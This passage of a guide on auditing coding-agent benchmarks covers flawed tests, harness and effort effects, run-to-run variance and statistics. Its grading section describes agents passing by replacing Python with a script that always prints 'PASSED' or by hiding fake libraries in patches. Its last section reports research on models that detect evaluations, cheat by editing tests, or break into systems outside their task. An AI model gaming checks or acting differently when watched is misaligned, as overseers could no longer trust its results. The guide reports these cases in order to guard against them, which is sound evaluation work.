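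Both errors arise because benchmarks grade patches with tests that developers wrote for another purpose. A developer writes tests to confirm one particular fix and to catch the bug if it returns. The tests can depend on details of that fix, and the developer has little reason to guard against wrong fixes that nobody has proposed.

### Correct patches that fail

Pylint, a program that looks for mistakes in Python code, comes with a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue behind the task pylint-4551 is a request for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, Python can't load the test file and none of its tests run.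 Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such tasks, but this one passed both their filter and OpenAI's 2024 screening.

The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task asks for. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* such that *x*<sup>*n*</sup> and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, and the issue reports that the function leaves it out. The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two others that the task doesn't describe, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

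OpenAI called the pylint tests "narrow" because they require one way of writing the fix, and the SymPy tests "wide" because they check work the task didn't mention. By July 2026 OpenAI had renamed these problems "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts".

Strict tests can be harder to spot than a missing function name. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives the example of django-16667, where a date field crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The issue calls only for the crash to be fixed, but the test requires the exact return value `"0-0-0"`. A patch that returns the submitted values unchanged therefore fails, even though the field already does this for other invalid dates.

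Sometimes the grading software is at fault. In SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found a test runner that started up to 128 parallel processes on small test files and crashed before running any tests. In 44 other runs, the agent had edited a test data file that the hidden tests also change. The grader couldn't apply the hidden tests on top of those edits, so it failed the patches without testing them.

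### Wrong patches that pass

According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to robot software, OpenAI's 2024 screening checked only whether tests reject valid patches and did little to remove weak tests.

One weak test comes from seaborn, a plotting library. The issue behind seaborn-3010 is a request for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, *x* and *y*. The developer's test uses inputs that both have missing values. One agent's patch drops the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if the two then differ in length. It passes the test but raises an error when only *x* has a missing value.

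*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong patches that pass a task's tests by having GPT-4o write extra tests. The researchers ran each new test on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had already passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were too weak. The team found 26 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong.

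They also repaired the parser, the program that reads the test log and works out which tests passed. The original parser mishandled entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded part of a test's description, "Regression for #9362", as a test name. Repairing the parser exposed 79 more wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, almost as many as the new tests did. With both corrections, the leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the runner-up.

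A simpler check is to run the project's whole test suite, since SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) did this for 877 passing patches from three agents and found that 68 (7.8%) broke something elsewhere in the project. Counting these patches as failures lowered the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average.

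Next, the researchers looked for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch. GPT-4o-mini read both patches and wrote tests that it expected to pass on one and fail on the other. The researchers ran each test 20 times per patch to remove unreliable tests. They found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%). In sympy-22714, for example, creating a point with automatic simplification turned off wrongly raises an error about imaginary coordinates. The developer corrected the check that raises this error, but the agent's patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off. As a result, SymPy accepted points that do have imaginary coordinates.

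A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. The 29.6% is therefore not an error rate. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, assuming the inspected patches are typical of the rest.

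*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest figure. A language model first wrote tests for code around the fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had previously passed (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

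Stronger tests can be too strict. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that adding tests can't increase the number of patches that pass from a fixed set. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the newly failing patches are wrong. Before their main evaluation, Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests.

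Some doubtful cases probably remain. In django-10973, the task is to pass a database password through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but the patches from 25 agents don't, so they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The issue, at least as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so careful reviewers could disagree about whether those 25 patches are wrong.

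### OpenAI's two audits

In an audit of SWE-bench Verified published in February 2026, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each task and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked any flaws they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

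| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 flawed tasks are 59% of the 138 that OpenAI audited and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The total number of flawed tasks is probably higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. But flaws are probably more common in the audited tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for that. This choice also makes the audit a poor way to find weak tests, which make tasks easier to pass.

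Aggarwal and Hu estimated how common strict tests are across whole benchmarks. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write from the description would pass. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks with known answers, this procedure caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

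To check the flags on SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed. Because looser tests will always let some bad patches through, they also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The gap suggests that many of the original failures were false rejections, but it doesn't show that every newly passing patch is correct.

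Deng and colleagues had described all the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as human-verified and resolvable. OpenAI's second audit, in July 2026, covered the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, Codex-based agents investigated each task inside its repository and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). These two counts are the basis for the estimate of about 30% that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation.

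In this audit, OpenAI also looked for misleading instructions and weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass, in addition to strict tests and missing requirements. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of tasks are broken

If the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the sound tasks and passes a share *q* of the broken ones. Then

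0.7*s* + 0.3*q* = 0.803.

Even if *s* is 100%, *q* must be at least 34%. If *s* is 95%, *q* is 46%. Anthropic has since reported a score of 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 on Deng and colleagues' original tasks, which would put *q* at 77% or more.

An agent can still pass a task with overly strict tests because the tests reject only some correct solutions. The agent may make the same choice as the developer, especially if the project's other code suggests it. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. A task with weak tests may be easier to pass than one with sound tests.

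Agents can also pass strict tests when they have access to the answer. A model trained on a project's later release may reproduce the name the tests require, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, and an agent with internet access may look up the fix. A high score on a benchmark therefore doesn't rule out that many of its tasks are broken.

### What the two errors do to a score

Let *p* be the share of attempts that produce a correct patch, *r* the share of correct patches that the tests fail, and *a* the share of wrong patches that they pass. The observed pass rate is then

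*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If *p* = 70%, *r* = 24% and *a* = 8.5%, then out of 1,000 attempts, 700 patches are correct and 532 of those pass. Of the 300 wrong patches, about 26 pass. The observed rate is 0.532 + 0.0255 = 0.5575, or 55.8%, more than 14 points below the true rate. About 95% of the patches that pass are correct, but so are 38% of those that fail.

With these error rates, tests underrate agents whose true success rate *p* is above about 26% and overrate agents below it. The two errors cancel at that point, where *pr* = (1 − *p*)*a*, or *p* = *a*/(*a* + *r*). The tests also shrink the gaps between agents. Each point of true difference adds only 1 − *r* − *a* = 0.675 points to the observed gap, so two agents that are 10 points apart would appear to be less than 7 apart.

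Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, audited the tests in DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

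VentureBeat's wording matches the definitions of *r* and *a*. But Datacurve's own site mentions "8% false positives and 25% false negatives" without saying what the percentages are shares of, and the numbers are slightly different. The denominator matters, as the expected score of an agent that is right 70% of the time shows:

| What 24% and 8.5% are shares of | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| Correct patches and wrong patches | 55.8% |
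| All attempts, for both figures | 54.5% |
| Failing patches and passing patches | 68.1% |

VentureBeat's version also can't apply equally to every agent. If tests failed 24% of every agent's correct patches, no agent could score above 76%, yet scores on SWE-Bench Pro have reached 80.3% and higher. The false rejection rate depends on which correct patches an agent writes, so an agent that often guesses the developer's choices will have a lower rate. An evaluator therefore can't use Datacurve's average to correct another agent's score.

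There are other reasons to treat the audit as rough evidence. With only 30 tasks per benchmark, one task whose tests reject every correct patch could raise the share of attempts wrongly failed by up to 3.3 percentage points. Any mistake by the judging model also counts as a mistake by the tests. Datacurve also used the results to promote its own benchmark over a rival. According to AI Engineer's *Datacurve*, the company sells training data, training environments and benchmarks to AI companies. But OpenAI's audit, which doesn't depend on Datacurve's judge, supports the broader conclusion that SWE-Bench Pro often rejected correct work.

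### How Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro V2 shows how much work it takes to repair a benchmark of this size. Dan and colleagues started with the 731 public tasks and proceeded as follows:

1. They repaired 40 tasks whose reference patches included test files or whose instructions didn't follow the standard template.

2. They ran an automated audit for mismatches between instructions and tests, badly judged difficulty and openings for cheating. It flagged 387 tasks. Engineers revised them in batches and reran the audit until about 700 of the 731 passed.

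3. They ran two more automated audits. In one, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. In the other, four agent setups attempted every task, and a language model decided whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure. This flagged 39 more.

4. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the 200 flagged tasks. They added missing requirements to the instructions, without revealing how the developer wrote the fix, and didn't change tests to match.

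5. Dan and colleagues put each repair through the blind check described earlier, in which an engineer new to the task solves it from the revised text. Of the 200 flagged tasks, they eventually repaired 68, left 43 unchanged and discarded 89.

6. A final review of the whole set led to edits on 340 more tasks, mostly to the scripts and lists that control grading.

7. They confirmed that the reference patch passes, and an empty patch fails, on each of the 642 tasks that remained.

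One repair involved a task in vuls, a security scanner. Two agents followed the instruction to fall back on an application's folder name and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues checked solved the task, which no agent setup had solved before.

They repaired 391 of the 480 tasks and discarded the other 89. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

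| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | False rejection |
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 | False rejection |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | False rejection |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| Weak tests | 1 | 33 | False acceptance |
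| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them necessarily gave wrong grades. In 223 of them, the only individual change was to grading files, often to stop a script from running the project's whole test suite when only a few tests counted.

Dan and colleagues also changed how they run and grade agents. While an agent works, its container can reach only the server that hosts the model, so the agent can't download the fix. Afterwards, they save its patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the original container and run the tests there. This prevents an agent from passing by replacing the Python program with a script that always prints "PASSED", which was possible in the old setup. An agent can still hide a fake software library in its patch, so they inspect the patches for that separately.

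The repaired benchmark is much better protected against rejecting correct patches than against accepting wrong ones. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the tasks, so the tests wrongly rejected at most 0.6% of its attempts. That score puts no limit on how many wrong patches passed. The engineers discarded 33 tasks with weak tests but wrote almost no new tests for the rest. Yu, Cao and colleagues were able to strengthen the tests for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and for about the same share of a 150-task sample from the original SWE-Bench Pro. The tests for some of the 642 tasks probably still accept wrong patches.

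### SWE-Bench Pro Verified

Zheng, Shang and colleagues released a separate corrected version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in September 2026. Aggarwal and Hu report that it revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Dan and colleagues compare it with their own competing version, so their comparison is not independent.

| | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | SWE-Bench Pro Verified |
|---|---|---|
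| Where the search for defects began | All 731 public tasks | 119 tasks with publicly reported problems |
| Tasks changed individually | 391 repaired, 89 discarded | 102 revised |
| How the team checked repairs | An engineer solved the task from the text alone | Models attempted the task |
| Internet access during a run | Only the model's server | Everything except a list of blocked sites |

Starting from public reports takes less work, but it misses defects that nobody has reported. Trial runs by models are also weaker evidence that an instruction is complete, because a model that has memorized the fix can pass even if the text leaves out a necessary detail. An engineer who has never seen the task is much less likely to know the fix already.

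Dan and colleagues prefer to edit instructions rather than tests, arguing that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Adding to an instruction also changes what it measures. Wu and colleagues note that solving an original issue and implementing a carefully written specification are different tasks, and evaluators should report which one they used.

Loosening a test keeps the original request but can let incorrect patches pass. In one task, Aggarwal and Hu's looser test accepted any absolute file path that named pylint, including wrong ones such as `/tmp/pylint`. A carefully loosened test is the better repair if the evaluation is meant to measure how agents handle vague requests, but adding the missing detail to the request makes more sense if the goal is to measure whether an agent can build what a specification describes.

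### Recording the evidence for a verdict

An evaluator who calls a patch "correct" or "resolved" may mean that it passed a few selected tests or that a person checked it against the requirements. Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of patch correctness, from older program-repair tools to coding agents, and proposed recording five things about every verdict. The last column shows these for Wang and colleagues' verdict on the patch for sympy-22714.

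| What to record | Question | Answer for sympy-22714 |
|---|---|---|
| Test origin and exposure | Who wrote the test, and did the agent see it? | GPT-4o-mini wrote it after the agent had finished |
| Behaviour covered | Which cases does it check? | A point with an imaginary coordinate, created with simplification off |
| Source of the expected result | How does anyone know the right answer? | The reference patch raises an error |
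| Reliability of the run | Did the test really run, and does the result repeat? | The researchers ran it 20 times on each patch |
| Final judgement | Who decided that the patch was wrong, and how? | A researcher compared both patches with the issue and the existing behaviour |

The record doesn't combine its rows into a score, because strength in one row doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a test can run perfectly and still expect the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether two auditors would fill in the record the same way.

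Deciding whether a patch is correct is often the hardest part of an audit. In one study that Wu and colleagues reviewed, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. An audit that labels every patch either "correct" or "wrong" hides such disagreement.

### A checklist for auditing a test suite

1. Run the reference patch and an empty patch on every task, several times. The reference patch should always pass and the empty one should always fail. If either result changes between runs, look for unreliable tests or a faulty environment.

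2. Compare some of the raw test logs with the recorded results. Make sure that every graded test exists and ran, and that the parser read its result correctly.

3. Read the task beside its tests. List every name, value, message and ordering that the tests require. Mark whether the task states it, the project's existing code settles it, or a developer could reasonably choose something else.

4. Give a sample of tasks to engineers who haven't seen the tests or the fix. If an engineer's correct solution fails, find out which requirement the task left out.

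5. Run the project's full test suite on patches that passed, and compare the results with those of the reference patch.

6. Look for wrong patches that pass. Write tests for inputs the developer didn't try, or make small errors in the reference patch and see whether the tests notice. If an agent's patch behaves differently from the reference patch, check the task's requirements before calling it wrong.

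7. Review random samples of both passing and failing patches. If the pass rate is *O*, a share *w* of the passing patches is wrong and a share *c* of the failing ones is correct, then the true rate is *O*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *O*)*c*. With *O* = 80%, *w* = 10% and *c* = 40%, this is also 80%. An accurate overall score can hide many wrong grades.

8. After any repair, regrade old patches. Correct ones that passed before should still pass, and known wrong ones should still fail.

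9. Publish the number of patches reviewed, how you chose them, and how many were correct, wrong or uncertain. State the denominator of every error rate.

10. Give each repaired version of the benchmark its own number, and don't compare scores across versions. Repeat the audit when much stronger agents appear, because they may write correct solutions that earlier agents never tried.

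## Running the agent and reporting its score

Two teams can run the same model on the same tasks, grade it with the same tests and still report different scores. Ghaderi and colleagues (2026) audited well-known agent benchmark papers and often couldn't tell from them why such scores differed. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the conditions before the first run and publishing them with the score.

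| Condition | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version | Claude Opus 5 |
| Harness | Name, version and any changed settings | Claude Code 2.1.278 with web tools off |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, under the harness's own name for it | xhigh |
| Limits | Time, turns, tokens and money, and what happens when an attempt reaches a limit | 50 minutes, then grade the patch as it stands |
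| Hardware | Processors and memory for each container | 8 processors, 16 GB |
| Network | What the agent can reach | Only the model's server |
| Attempts | Number per task, and the rule for rerunning one | One |
| Cost | Average per task | $2.90 |

The hardware example comes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI models. The other examples come from Dan and colleagues, whose cost figure is an average for their Claude Code runs.

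### The harness

CAIS ran GPT and Claude models on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a terminal. It also ran the GPT models in Codex, OpenAI's harness. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the scores the models' developers had reported.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
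| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Codex raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores by 4 to 15 points and GPT-5's by 25, but Claude Opus 4.6 did better in Terminus-2 than in Anthropic's report. As a result, Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2 but trails it by 4.3 points in the developers' reports.

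CAIS doesn't explain why Codex helps so much, but OpenAI may have trained the models to use Codex's tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models trained on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points in another.

Liu and Han also checked how much of a harness effect is due to chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the result on 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same as an unchanged rerun. Switching the model changed the result on 26%. No harness was better on average across the seven models.

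Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a set of about 445 easier tasks, probably because it doesn't resume a response that hits the output limit. Hitting the limit ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. The difference in cost between harnesses also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much.

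The gaps of 12 and 15 points for the smaller GPT-5.4 models are too large to be due to chance, but Liu and Han's results give reason not to expect the same gap with another model. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends a common harness for comparing models and the production agent for deciding what to deploy, so an evaluator who wants to do both needs a run with each.

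### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. Reporting it only as "default settings" is not adequate, because defaults differ. In October 2026, according to *Skill Roulette* (2026), the default was medium for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and low for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models at several effort levels on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In containers with the known fixes sealed off, Kimi K3 rose from 54.5% at its lowest setting to 70.5% at its highest, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1% at both low and xhigh. In the original containers, GPT-5.6 Sol had appeared to gain a lot from effort, rising from 61.4% to 77.3%.

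Higher effort cost more even when it made no difference to the result. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level in the original containers, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. The scores are rough because each model attempted each task only once per level. The 95% interval around 59.1% runs from 44% to 72%.

### Time limits and hardware

The rule for grading attempts that run out of time can affect a score more than the time limit itself. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's attempts reached the 50-minute limit. Dan and colleagues graded whatever patch existed, and 65 passed. If they had counted timeouts as failures, as Epoch AI describes for DeepSWE, Gemini's score would have fallen from 94.9% to 84.7%. Sun and colleagues followed a rule that fails any SWE-Bench Pro attempt costing more than $5, even if the patch passes, which puts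 high-effort runs at a disadvantage.

Memory can also change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings and kept everything else the same. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The system killed any container that exceeded this amount at the strictest setting, and there was no cap at the loosest.

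Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict limits to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended resources. The success rate barely changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then raised the success rate by almost 4 points, although infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points. The agent could now install large packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory, so it solved tasks it couldn't before. Between the strictest and loosest settings, the success rate rose by 6 points.

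The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends specifying both a container's guaranteed memory and the higher limit at which the system kills it. It also advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. This rule of thumb is useful, but it comes mostly from one company's models on one benchmark.

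When any of these conditions changes, old and new scores are no longer comparable. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, containers and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the new setup its own version number and re-evaluated the most important models.

### How many attempts to make

Even with every condition fixed, the score changes from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. They ran each setup ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup.

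Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, didn't make the scores stable. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can still change a token, and every later step builds on that token. On the task django-9296, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

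If the standard deviation between runs is *σ* and the true difference between two agents is *δ*, the number of full benchmark runs that each agent needs is about

2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*² ≈ 15.7*σ*²/*δ*².

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the standard deviation, *σ*, is typically 1.5 points. At that *σ*, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two agents at the usual 5% significance level requires 9 runs per agent. A 1-point difference requires 36.

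### pass@1 and pass@k

Repeated attempts allow an evaluator to report two different scores. The first, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt solves a task. The second, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, the estimates are

pass@1 = *c*/*n* and pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

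Suppose an agent makes four attempts and two succeed. Then pass@1 is 2/4 = 0.5. There are C(4, 2) = 6 ways to pick two of the four attempts, and only one picks both failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. The chance that both picked attempts succeed, which Bjarnason and colleagues write as pass^2, is 1/6 ≈ 0.17.

Pass@1 is the right score for comparing an agent with a developer who submits one patch. Extra attempts only help an agent if someone or something picks out the right patch, and a real issue has no hidden tests to do this. Pass@*k* is therefore the score an agent would get if a perfect reviewer picked a correct patch whenever one of its *k* attempts produced one.

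The gap between the measures also shows how consistent an agent is. DeepSWE-preview, a model unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark, had a pass@1 of 34.4% in one harness. Its pass@5 was 52.9%, and it solved 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and the agent would have solved almost no task all five times. So the agent solved some tasks reliably and had almost no chance at many others.

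Extra attempts are worth more to a team that can check the results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Runs of one combination typically varied more than the six averages did, and comparing two combinations on three runs each would have picked the worse one 28% to 44% of the time. But choosing the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, reliably produced a better program. The team could choose the best attempt because it had a separate set of flights for scoring each one.

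### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how far a score might move if the benchmark had drawn a different sample of similar tasks. The Wilson interval is a good choice for one attempt per task. If an agent solves a share *p* of *N* tasks, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*N*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/(4*N*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*N*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), breaks down near 100%. For an agent that solves 50 of 51 tasks, its upper limit is 101.8%.

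Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so *p* is 0.9938. The middle of the interval is 0.9908 and the margin is 0.0067, so the interval runs from 98.4% to 99.8%.

The 51 hardest tasks give much less precise results:

| System | Tasks solved | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 in mini-swe-agent | 45 of 51 | 88.2% | 76.6% to 94.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 46 of 51 | 90.2% | 79.0% to 95.7% |

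Astra's two-point lead is one task. On the full 642 tasks, Kimi K3 is ahead by four.

These intervals don't account for faulty tests, contamination or a different time limit. The 51 tasks also aren't a random sample, because Dan and colleagues chose them from tasks that at least two of five model families had failed.

If the agent attempts each task several times, the evaluator should first average the results for each task. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those averages divided by √*N*, where *N* is the number of tasks. Counting every attempt as a separate task would make the confidence interval too narrow, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

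### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents' scores can differ reliably even when their confidence intervals overlap. Much of each interval's width comes from uncertainty about whether the benchmark drew easy or hard tasks, which affects both agents alike if they attempt the same tasks. A paired comparison removes this shared uncertainty by looking at the tasks that only one agent solved. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing paired differences with their standard errors.

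Dan and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in both Pi and OpenCode. It solved 616 tasks in Pi and 627 in OpenCode, and the separate Wilson intervals for the two solve rates overlap (94.1% to 97.2% and 96.2% to 98.6%). The runs disagreed on 23 tasks, with 6 passing only in Pi and 17 only in OpenCode. If the harnesses were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to pass only in Pi or only in OpenCode, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. The paired interval for OpenCode's lead is 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

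This is still weak evidence, because Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons and one of them could easily look significant by chance. Their result for Inkling is much stronger, because Inkling solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi.

The coin-toss test also requires a lead of at least six tasks to reach the 5% level, even if one agent wins every disagreement, because five wins out of five have a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. On a benchmark as small as 51 tasks, six is almost 12 percentage points. The top four systems on the hard tasks solved between 45 and 50, so no difference between them can pass this test. More attempts per task would help, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging over attempts can detect differences several times smaller.

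### Whether the setting looks real to the agent

An agent that recognises that it is being evaluated may behave differently than it would in real use. This is a bigger problem for claims about conduct, such as whether an agent obeys an instruction not to change the repository's tests, than for claims about how many bugs it can fix.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They used Petri, a tool in which one model audits another. The auditor plays the user and makes up the files and command outputs that the other model sees. In five scenarios, it asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix code that had a test that was impossible to pass, and told it not to change the tests.

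To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one transcript from an audit and one from real use of Claude Code, and asked which was real. The judge picked the audit transcript as the real one only 4.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to work from, the rate rose to 32.8%.

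Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. This is somewhat reassuring, but the judge could still identify about two-thirds of them as audits, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real. They also found that better files and tools can't make an implausible scenario realistic. In an audit where the model learned that it would be shut down, the rate at which the audit passed as real stayed near zero until they rewrote the scenario.

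Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use real codebases, but other details may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Epoch AI's harness, for example, shows the model how many tokens it has left after every turn. A closed network is another clue, but it is usually necessary. An evaluator can still use the production prompt and tools, then have a judge compare the trajectories with records of real use. The harness could also greatly affect the model's conduct. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments in which a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell more than 100-fold under a production harness and prompt.

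### A results statement to copy

These scores have no settled reporting format, although the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026. The statement below uses invented names and numbers. Its interval for pass@1 is calculated from the 200 task averages. Treating the 800 attempts as independent would give an interval of 66.8% to 73.2%, which is too narrow.

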